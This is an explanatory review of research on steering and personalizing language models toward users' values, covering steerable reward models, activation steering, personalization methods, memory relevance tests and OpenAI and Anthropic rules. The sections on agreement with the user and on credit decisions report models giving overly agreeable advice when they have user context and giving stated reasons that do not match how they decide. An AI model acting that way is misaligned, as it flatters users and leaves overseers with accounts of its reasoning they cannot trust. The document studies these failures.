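A reward model can also take the perspective as an input. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe a method that requires no further training. A language model receives a question, the candidate responses, the definition of one attribute (such as care for others) and five similar questions with scored responses. It writes a short explanation and scores every candidate on that attribute. After repeating this for each attribute, the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target:

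$$y^* = \arg\min_y \sqrt{\sum_k (s_k(y) - t_k)^2}$$

where s is the predicted score on attribute k and t is the level the user wants. Suppose the attributes are care for animals and personal liberty, and the scores for P, Q and R are (0.9, 0.2), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6).

| User's target (care, liberty) | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Distance to R | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.41 | P |
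| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.41 | Q |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.14 | R |

The system scores the answers once and can reuse the scores for any user. Moving the target is enough to change the answer.

Adams and colleagues built two tests from existing data. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) contains questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, with chatbot replies that annotators linked to six moral values, including care, liberty and authority. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In both tests, the correct choice is the response whose human ratings are closest to the target. The table shows accuracy averaged over 60 targets for MIC and 50 for HelpSteer2.

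| Method | MIC, 3B model | MIC, 70B model | HelpSteer2, 3B model | HelpSteer2, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target described in the prompt | 55.1% | 54.8% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Attribute scores compared with the target | 58.1% | 58.9% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

Scoring beat prompting in every case, but guessing would get about half of these choices right, and even the 70-billion-parameter model got only 58.9% right on moral questions. The method also selects from existing answers, so it cannot give the user a perspective that none of them expresses.

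### Controlling the strength of a value

People can hold the same value with different strengths. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition of steerability to cover these differences. If a user asks for value *a* at strength λ, the measured strength of *a* in the response should be close to λ.

The researchers used four levels, from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"), and gave ten models 500 prompts with instructions covering 32 values. Another language model then ranked each response against texts whose strength the researchers had already estimated, which placed the response on a scale from −10 to 10. The researchers preferred ranking because direct scores were unstable: different models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value for 48% of items. Ranking was still noisy, with disagreement on 29% of items.

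Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted most when instructed to embrace or reject a value. Phi-4 and Claude-4 shifted least, especially when instructed to reject one. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may rank differently. Some values were harder to shift than others. Conformity barely moved, and hedonism rose when models were prompted to increase it but fell little when they were prompted to reduce it.

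Combining values was less predictable. When the prompt included two similar values, their effects roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, one tended to dominate. With five values at different strengths, the one set to +2 largely determined the response, and negative settings usually weakened a value without reversing it. Someone who cares strongly about animals and somewhat about tradition might therefore get nearly the same answer as someone who cares only about animal rights.

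Value profiles written for groups helped a little in a separate test. Kim and colleagues built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of a survey dataset and predicted each group's most common answer. The averages were:

| Model | Group's name only | Group's value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

### How training for chat affects steerability

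The training that makes a model a good assistant can make it harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Each test gave the model a task description and some examples, often one person's earlier answers, and asked it to predict the next output. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose significantly in 7. Two of the seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants learn in training. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2, so the models hadn't simply become worse at learning from examples.

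They suspect that instruction training gives models strong expectations that a few examples cannot override. Their remedy, spectrum tuning, trains the original model on sequences from many tasks. Each sequence usually has a description followed by several outputs from the same person or source, and the model learns only from the outputs. The table shows results on questions from the World Values Survey, where the models saw up to 21 of a person's earlier answers. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

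| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: instruction-trained | Accuracy: spectrum-tuned | Calibration error: original | Calibration error: instruction-trained | Calibration error: spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

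Instruction training lowered accuracy by only one or two points here. Confidence changed much more, at least for Gemma and Qwen, whose calibration errors rose to about 20 points. An assistant that is highly confident but wrong about someone's view is less likely to ask or to offer an alternative.

Spectrum tuning fixed most of this, but the resulting models scored lower than instruction-trained ones on general ability tests and often failed to follow requests such as "in five words". Sorensen, Newman and colleagues suggest that the two goals may conflict so much that developers need separate models, or a way to combine them when generating an answer.

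Kim and colleagues report more encouraging results, with many chat-trained models moving toward a named value. This is probably because a familiar value such as benevolence already has a clear meaning for the model, whereas one person's mix of opinions does not. Steering toward "animal rights" may therefore work well even if steering toward a specific user's view of meat does not.

### Side effects

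Steering can change things the user didn't ask to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having models rewrite texts to change some combination of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. It divides the error into miscalibration (moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction) and side effects (moving in other directions).

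Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model raises it by 0.4 while also raising length by 0.3. The text has moved a total distance of

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5$$

The side-effect score is the unrequested movement divided by this total, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the miscalibration is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In the tests, the best model's median side-effect score was 0.718, and larger models were not much better than smaller ones. Telling the models not to change anything else did not help. Generating many versions and keeping the best one helped, but it took a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error, though side effects remained.

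These are features of style, which a computer can measure by fixed rules. Values are harder to measure, but the same problem arises. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, studied activation steering, which adds a direction associated with a value to the numbers inside a network as it generates text. They tested a small model on 200 questions about climate, using four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future people.

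The directions for different values overlap. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap of 0.7, moving the model one unit along the first also moves it 0.7 units along the second. To move the model only along the first, Pan and colleagues would add 1.96 units of the first direction and subtract 1.37 units of the second. The movement along the first is then 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1, and the movement along the second is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0.

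| Steering | Stronger on the chosen value than the unsteered answer | Stronger on the other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Both middle columns would be 50% if steering had no effect. Most of the improvement came from weakening the other values, and the chosen value still became stronger only slightly more often than chance.

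Some spillover may reflect how values go together in people. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reduces spillover by changing only a small set of neurons, but notes that closely related values cannot be fully separated. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that steering a model along one cultural dimension also moves it along another, and that the two dimensions are correlated across countries in the World Values Survey (r = 0.474). That correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variation, so a model has little reason to assume that someone who holds one value also holds the other. A user who asks for the animal-rights case should not automatically also get a case against private farming.

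### Caricature

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues warn that steering toward a broad group risks stereotyping its members or flattening their views. They do not measure this, but the work on value profiles gives some evidence. Knowing all of a person's recorded demographic traits improved predictions only slightly on most datasets, though party and ideology did help predict political opinions. The groups that best explained toxicity ratings were spread almost evenly across demographic categories.

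The prompt "answer as a 60-year-old man from Texas" gives a model little information about how to answer most questions, and the model may fill the gap with a stereotype. Suppose 70% of farmers think eating meat is fine and 30% have doubts about how farms treat animals. An assistant that always answers as a confident defender of meat would misrepresent that 30%.

Common tests can reward a model for always giving a group's most common view. Kim and colleagues scored their group profiles on whether the model predicted the group's most common answer, so an assistant that always gave the view held by 70% of the group would get full marks on that question. Comparing the model's answers with the group's full distribution would penalize this. Describing a perspective by its values also avoids some of the problem, because "someone who thinks animals matter as much as people" leaves less to guess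 than a demographic label does.

### The same answer for different reasons

An assistant can give the answer a perspective implies without following that perspective's reasoning. Someone who avoids beef to reduce emissions and someone who avoids it to spare animals would both refuse a hamburger. They may disagree about replacing it with chicken, which usually produces fewer emissions but kills more animals for the same amount of meat. A test that asked only about hamburgers would not show which reasoning the assistant was using.

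In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) looked for this problem in organizations' decisions. They estimated how much weight an organization's past decisions gave to each factor in a case, then did the same for a language model's decisions. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 when the weights match in proportion, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

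On 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, ten models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Telling the models how strongly the court weighted each factor raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. Models whose weights matched the court's also tended to reach its verdicts (r = 0.85), so in this test a model's verdicts were a fairly good guide to its reasoning.

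They then tested five models on 600 old German credit decisions, split equally between good and bad risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracy was similar (52.5% and 48.3%). Models with similar accuracy can therefore have very different policies. But both accuracy scores are close to chance, so the experiment doesn't show models matching an organization's decisions in different ways.

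Steering was also uneven. When the researchers described the bank's policy, the models gave more weight to factors such as the state of an applicant's checking account and the length of the loan. But their reliance on foreign-worker status fell or stayed the same, even though the bank had relied on it. Weller and Barkett cannot tell whether safety training caused this or whether the models cannot adopt an arbitrary policy. The models' stated reasons were not a reliable guide to how they made decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases but gave it little weight in its decisions.

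### The default

Steerability answers much of the fragmentation objection. One model can act on conflicting labels because the user or operator supplies the information that the labels lack. But many users will give no such information when they ask whether it is wrong to eat meat. The best prediction of their view is then the spread of opinion in the whole population, which brings back the 65–35 split. The assistant needs a default for these cases, and the earlier points about aggregation rules, hedges and Overton answers apply to it.

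Steerability changes how much the choice of default matters and can change which default is best. Suppose adjusting the setting takes effort worth 1 point of value to a user, and users do it only if they gain more than that. The table shows the average value users get after subtracting that effort, using the same invented values as before.

| Default answer | Nobody can steer | Half of each group knows how | Everyone knows how |
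|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.90 | 2.78 | 3.65 |
| Q | 2.40 | 2.98 | 3.55 |
| R | 2.05 | 2.73 | 3.40 |

If everyone can steer, P replaces Q as the best default on average, because the 35% who like P least also care most about getting Q and will switch to it. A developer could therefore set a default that suits people with mild preferences and rely on the others to change it. This works only if people know about the setting. If half of them don't, Q is still the better default on average. The developer also needs to know how strongly people feel, which cannot be learned from anonymous votes.

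A developer who wants to protect people who never change a setting would still choose R. The difference between the defaults shrinks as more people steer, and it would disappear if steering took no effort and everyone did it.

A model also has a default perspective when nobody has chosen one for it. In the tests by Adams and colleagues, models without a target tended to pick responses that scored high on the moral values, and reward models leaned further toward high scores on HelpSteer2. When the target was low on every attribute, prompting worked poorly because the model kept choosing the responses it favoured by default. The scoring method was less affected because the language model only rated the responses and a fixed formula chose among them. Kim and colleagues similarly found that values such as security were already so strong by default that there was little room to raise them.

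Someone also has to decide which perspectives to offer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues note that developers may want to exclude some, such as hateful ones, and that this choice can be as arbitrary as deciding which answers are reasonable. If the only options for the question about meat are "for" and "against", neither fits a user who accepts hunting but objects to factory farms. If the operator picks the perspective, for example on a supermarket's website, users may read Q without knowing this.

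## Adapting the assistant to each user

Steering depends on users saying which perspective they want. With personalization, an assistant can also infer this from their choices or past conversations. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, classify personalization as a form of steerability in which the perspective is the user's own.

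In principle, personalization removes the need for one answer that suits everyone. But people who ask the same question then get different answers, often without knowing it. This is a second kind of fragmentation, because each user has a different assistant.

### Learning how preferences vary

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that learns how annotators' preferences differ, then estimates a new user's preferences from a few of their choices. The algorithm needs several comparisons from each annotator, so soft labels are not enough, but it doesn't need personal details such as age or politics.

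A network called the encoder takes several of one annotator's comparisons and produces a bell-curve distribution over z, a short list of numbers that summarizes the person's tastes. The reward model takes a response together with a z drawn from that distribution, so the same response can score highly for one person and poorly for another. The Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A, z) - r(B, z))}}$$

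Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \Pr(\text{the person's choice} \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution for that annotator, and p(z) is a starting distribution shared by all annotators. The first term rises when z helps predict the annotator's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as q(z) moves away from p(z), which makes the encoder less likely to represent every quirk in a handful of choices as a distinct taste. Developers don't decide in advance what z means. If annotators differ mainly over detail, z should come to separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones.

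A simplified version of the meat example shows how this estimates which group a new user belongs to. Suppose z can take only four values, one for each group, and people choose against their own ranking 10% of the time. The table gives the chance that the user belongs to each group.

| Choices so far | P, R, Q | P, Q, R | Q, R, P | R, P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% | 35% | 20% |
| Prefers R to Q | 54% | 3% | 7% | 36% |
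| Also prefers P to R | 87% | 5% | 1% | 6% |

After two choices, the chance that P is the user's favourite rises from 45% to 92%. An assistant would gain little by asking about these three answers directly, since a user who has read all of them no longer needs the assistant to pick one. The method is useful if choices on other topics, such as zoos or leather shoes, help predict which answer about meat someone wants.

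The assistant learns slightly more from a user's choice between Q and R, which splits the population evenly, than from a choice between P and Q, which splits it 65–35. Poddar and colleagues select the comparisons that should reveal most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

To build the assistant, a developer trains one policy that takes z as an input and learns to score well for many values of z. Comparisons don't fix the size of the scores, so rewards can be far larger for one type of user than for another, which disrupts training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average predicted chance that a user with this z would prefer the response to the others in the data. This is again a Borda count, but it is computed separately for each type of user, so it no longer pools people who want opposite things. It still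 depends on which responses the data contain.

### Simulated users and real ones

Poddar and colleagues trained policies only for simulated robots. Their language model experiments tested reward models on simulated users. One set of users agreed about the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the middle two. The other users were based on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses scored separately for attributes such as helpfulness and honesty, and each type of user cared about one attribute. The researchers concentrated on pairs of responses on which users disagreed. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 correctly predicted a user's choice.

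| Test | Ordinary reward model | Distributional reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, conflicting pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

If two equally common types of user always disagree, any model that ignores who is asking, including a distributional reward model, gets half of the choices wrong. The new method beat both the ordinary model and the distributional one even when the researchers flipped a quarter of each new user's answers. When they flipped half, which leaves no information about the user, it did as well as the ordinary model.

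Accuracy fell from 75% to 61% when the number of user types rose from two to four, and real people probably differ in more than four ways. The method also assumes that a new user will answer a short survey drawn from a fixed list of questions. Poddar and colleagues wrote that large-scale, realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, tested a related method on real choices. They assume that each person has an ideal answer and prefers whatever is closer to it. Each ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by the whole population. Suppose there are two prototypes, a 50-word answer and a 350-word answer. A user with a weight of 0.7 on the short one has an ideal of 140 words, and would prefer a 100-word answer to a 200-word one. For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which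 takes fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward model. With too little data per person, though, modelling differences between people made predictions worse.

The gains from adapting to each user depended on whether people disagreed. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images to create two groups with opposite tastes. Their model correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared taste. On real judgments of summaries, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so modelling different tastes added almost nothing.

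Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the data. The team that collected the summary judgments gave labellers a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with the team often enough. In a large collection of image preferences, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment cannot show how much personalization would help where tastes differ naturally. The work on value profiles described earlier provides better evidence from real annotators.

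### The PRISM data

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who described their background and values in a survey. They then asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. For each opening message, participants saw up to four responses from different models and rated them on a slider, which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Participants then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses.

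Participants wrote their own prompts, so each conversation has ratings from only one person. Suppose Ana rates an answer about meat 80 and Ben rates a different one 40. Ben may dislike the view in his answer, his answer may be worse, or he may use the low end of the slider more often. Comparing Ben's ratings of several responses to the same prompt removes the effect of his slider habits. It still doesn't show how he would have rated Ana's answer, so researchers cannot separate personal taste from disagreement about a particular response.

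A method like variational preference learning can still train on PRISM, because it needs only each person's own comparisons. But PRISM is a poor check on whether two people whom the method places far apart would disagree about the same answer. That check would require many people to judge the same responses, and each person to judge many of them. Also, some of what looks like taste in PRISM is the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

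PRISM also provides little evidence about length, the most common cause of contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings.

In one survey, participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of a model fitting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. People evidently differ over whether they want an assistant to share their values, so a developer who adapts values for everyone overrides some users' preferences.

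### When a remembered preference applies

Many assistants now remember what users have told them, but even an accurate memory can be irrelevant to a request. An assistant that knows a user is vegetarian should use this when suggesting dinner for that user, but probably not when the user is planning a menu for guests who eat meat.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one stored preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Models first chose among four prepared replies, then answered the same requests in their own words. Another language model judged whether the written answers used the preference and suited the situation.

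| Model | Chose the right reply in both situations | Wrote a suitable answer in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
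| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models could often pick the right reply from a set of options, but when writing their own answers they usually followed the user's preference even when it didn't suit the situation. In one example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

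That example also shows why the low scores should be read with some caution. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer to wait, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, although in a sample of 200 pairs that the researchers had revised, two human annotators agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied. When scoring written answers, Lu and colleagues also excluded those that offered both options without committing to either.

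Clearer instructions helped a little. When the prompt distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it was relevant, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers fell from 71.0% to 54.0%, and its share of suitable pairs rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. Lu and colleagues tested stored preferences about things such as food, films and routines, but not moral or political views, where misapplying a memory could do more harm.

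### Agreement with the user

An assistant that adapts to its user may also become more willing to agree. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using real conversations from 38 American college students who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers gave language models each student's conversations, or a short memory profile of the student, and asked for advice on other people's personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another model judged whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing.

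Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice than with no context. The increase was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it had the full conversations, but its change with profiles was not significant. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory does not necessarily make a model more agreeable.

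Knowledge of the user doesn't explain all of the increase. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, when the context was an artificial conversation unrelated to the student. Something about long conversations apparently makes some models more agreeable.

Jain and colleagues also asked participants to rate political explanations that two models wrote with and without access to the participants' conversations. The conversations made the explanations reflect a participant's views more closely only when the model could infer those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Participants thought GPT 4.1 Mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. The sample is small, and all the models date from 2025.

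Whether such an explanation is a failure depends on what the user wanted. If a conservative asks for a conservative account of a tax bill, matching their view is faithful steering. If the same person asks what the bill does, and the assistant guesses their politics and slants the account to match, most people would call it sycophancy. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when an assistant reflects someone's perspective too much is a normative judgment. The same answer could therefore score well on a test of personalization and badly on a test of sycophancy.

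The algorithms described above cannot make this distinction, because they learn only which answers a person picks. Someone may always pick P because they find its arguments convincing or because they enjoy agreement. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that learns from this behaviour will give direct answers, whereas one that follows the student's goal of learning the subject might offer hints.

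### Shared answers and the cost of testing

If everyone who asks about meat gets R, two friends can discuss the same answer, and a critic can object to it. With personalization, one sibling might get P and the other Q, and each might mistake their own answer for the assistant's general view. Journalists and researchers would find it harder to show that an assistant is biased, since the answers they receive may differ from those other users get.

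Ziems and colleagues warn that personalized models could create echo chambers that reinforce people's beliefs. They say researchers still need to measure this, and call for studies of how these methods affect opinions in practice. The two-week study by Jain and colleagues measured what the models wrote and did not test whether participants' opinions changed.

Uniform answers risk reinforcing dominant views, as Slocum and colleagues describe. People already read different newspapers and ask assistants different questions, so giving everyone R would not by itself create a shared debate. The case for uniformity is strongest for facts that people need in common, such as the contents of a law or the date of an election.

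Personalization also makes an assistant harder to test before release. Suppose one user profile in 1,000 leads to harmful answers. A developer who tests 100 random profiles has about a 90% chance of finding none of them, and would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 1,000 prompts per profile, those 3,000 profiles would produce three million responses. Automated judges could score them, but people could read only a small sample.

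Developers can reduce the amount of testing by limiting what varies. If an assistant adapts only its length, layout and assumed level of knowledge, with three settings for each, there are 27 variants, and testing each on 1,000 prompts takes 27,000 responses. Those tests are enough only if nothing else changes, but Jain and colleagues found that a long conversation can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. They argue that tests without any user context may significantly underestimate sycophancy in real use.

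### What to adapt

Personalization is easiest to justify for length, format and difficulty, because a user can correct a wrong guess, for example by asking for a shorter answer, and the mistake affects nobody else. Ziems and colleagues note, though, that preferences change, so an assistant should not treat someone's brief interest in a hobby as permanent.

Facts and safety rules are poor candidates for adaptation to each user. Two users can need different explanations of how a vaccine works, but the assistant should tell both the same thing about whether it works.

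People disagree about whether an assistant should personalize moral and political content at all. Defenders of personalization can point out that an unadapted assistant still has a perspective, chosen by its developer, and that a religious user who asks for advice about a family quarrel may reasonably expect it to take their faith into account. Ignoring what someone has said about their values can be as disrespectful as assuming too much about them. Critics reply that a person asking whether something is wrong may want to find out whether they are mistaken, and that an assistant that has quietly adjusted to their opinions cannot help with that.

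Judging by the approval scores that Stray and colleagues report, adapting political answers to each user would gain little. An assistant that guessed each user's side would have to be right at least 78% of the time to win more approval than one that gave everyone the balanced answer. Participants rated GPT 4.1 Mini as understanding their politics in 71% of cases. The two figures measure different things, and a newer model might do better, but even perfect guessing would raise approval by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

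That calculation doesn't apply when users state their values and ask the assistant to use them, because the assistant doesn't have to guess them. An assistant could also use a stated belief to choose its examples and the objections it answers, while still giving the other side's case. For the question about meat, a user known to be vegetarian might get R with more detail on animal welfare and a link to the setting that added it. The user could then see that the assistant had adapted its answer and turn the setting off.

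Researchers have also studied limits of this kind directly. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, which Poddar and colleagues cite, proposes a taxonomy of the risks and a policy framework for models that learn from personal feedback.

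## What developers have assistants do now

Companies that deploy assistants have already had to choose a default for questions like the one about meat. Two of them publish detailed rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. Anthropic has written a constitution for its assistant, Claude, and a shorter list of behaviours for political topics. Both companies combine several of the options, depending on the type of question and who has given instructions.

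### Who can change the answer

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. Developers (the businesses that build products on the models) work within those rules, and users work within whatever the developer allows. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can explicitly override a user-level principle, while a guideline is a weaker default that context alone can override.

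Balance on contested questions is one of the defaults. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) argued that fixed rules suit high-stakes matters of safety and law, but not decisions about how to approach controversial topics. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 revision says the model should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level principles, which users can override, so a user who wants only the case for P can have it.

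Developers can also choose a slant, but McKay reports in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* that the February 2025 rules did not let them feign neutrality while pushing an agenda. Under those rules, a supermarket could have its assistant argue for Q, but could not have it present Q as a balanced answer. This would partly protect shoppers who don't know that the operator has picked a perspective, though the supermarket would not have to announce its choice.

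Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, operators and users. *Claude's new constitution* adds that Anthropic may issue guidelines on specific issues such as medical advice. Claude should put these ahead of more general helpfulness, and they should never conflict with the constitution. According to thezvi, the constitution relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's rules do. But Anthropic has written down fairly specific behaviours for political topics.

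### The rules for contested questions

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, it wrote that on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, it aims to help users explore several perspectives rather than give them a single answer.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out a similar default. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually make it, in terms the view's supporters would recognise as their own. These standards apply on Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses using Claude through the API can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

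The table sorts the published rules by type of request.

| Request | Intended behaviour | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question on a political topic | Give accurate facts | Both |
| A contested question, with no perspective chosen | Present several views without adding an opinion | Both |
| A request for one side's case | Make that case, within limits | Both |
| A business that wants its own slant | Follow the business, within limits | Both |
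| An unclear request | Cover the likely readings if possible, and ask if necessary | OpenAI |
| Choices about length, tone and layout | Adapt to the user | OpenAI |

Neither company's rules mention the meat question, but it fits both descriptions of a contested topic. Someone who asks it without choosing a perspective should therefore get something like R. It is less clear whether Claude should also withhold its own opinion. Anthropic has trained Claude to be generally willing to offer its views, except on controversial political and social topics such as abortion, gun control and immigration. Eating meat may or may not count as one of those topics.

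The rules also leave open which questions lack a consensus and which views the answer should include. Applying the definition of an Overton answer requires the same judgments.

### What the assistant may infer

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026, partly to cover memory and personalization. In one new example, which thezvi quotes, a user who said in an earlier conversation, "I'm a committed Democrat," asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. The good response explains the decision and gives the arguments of its supporters and critics. The bad one tells the user that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

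Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may still explicitly request a perspective, such as a partisan account, but that the model should not infer that they want one by guessing what they would like to hear. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives OpenAI's reason, which is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization.

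OpenAI treats style differently. In the same revision, it removed most of its detailed style guidance, on the grounds that the form of an answer should depend on each user's language, culture and preferences. According to Infobae, the company regards users' feedback and context as the evidence for those preferences. So the model may infer how long an answer someone wants, but not which side of an issue they want to hear. Length and layout are also what annotators disagree about most often in preference data.

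Between these two cases, the model may use what it remembers if it does so openly. When helping someone compare job offers, for instance, it can take into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, provided it states that assumption and lets them correct it. A vegetarian who asks whether to go to a family barbecue has not requested a vegetarian perspective, but advice that ignored their diet would be poor. The job example suggests, though it does not state, that the assistant should say it has taken their diet into account. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The Supreme Court question is one of the easier ones.

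OpenAI also addresses cases where a user's preference doesn't fit a later request. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse. According to Clubic, if they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should check once and then order it. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask, because the instruction was about their own impulses.

The PairPref tests showed that models don't yet behave this way reliably. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully reflect the updated Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) includes a similar warning about Claude. The published rules are good evidence of what the companies intend, but weaker evidence of how their models will respond to users.

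### How the rules enter training

Anthropic is the more specific of the two about how it gets Claude to follow its rules on politics. One method is the system prompt, a set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation on Anthropic's own site. The other is character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to traits the company has written down. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024.

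This extends the case for a stated guideline from annotation to the reward. If the trait is to give several perspectives without a verdict, R should score higher than P whether 55% or 5% of the public would rather read R. Vote shares could still matter where the traits don't settle the choice, for example between two versions of R that differ in length.

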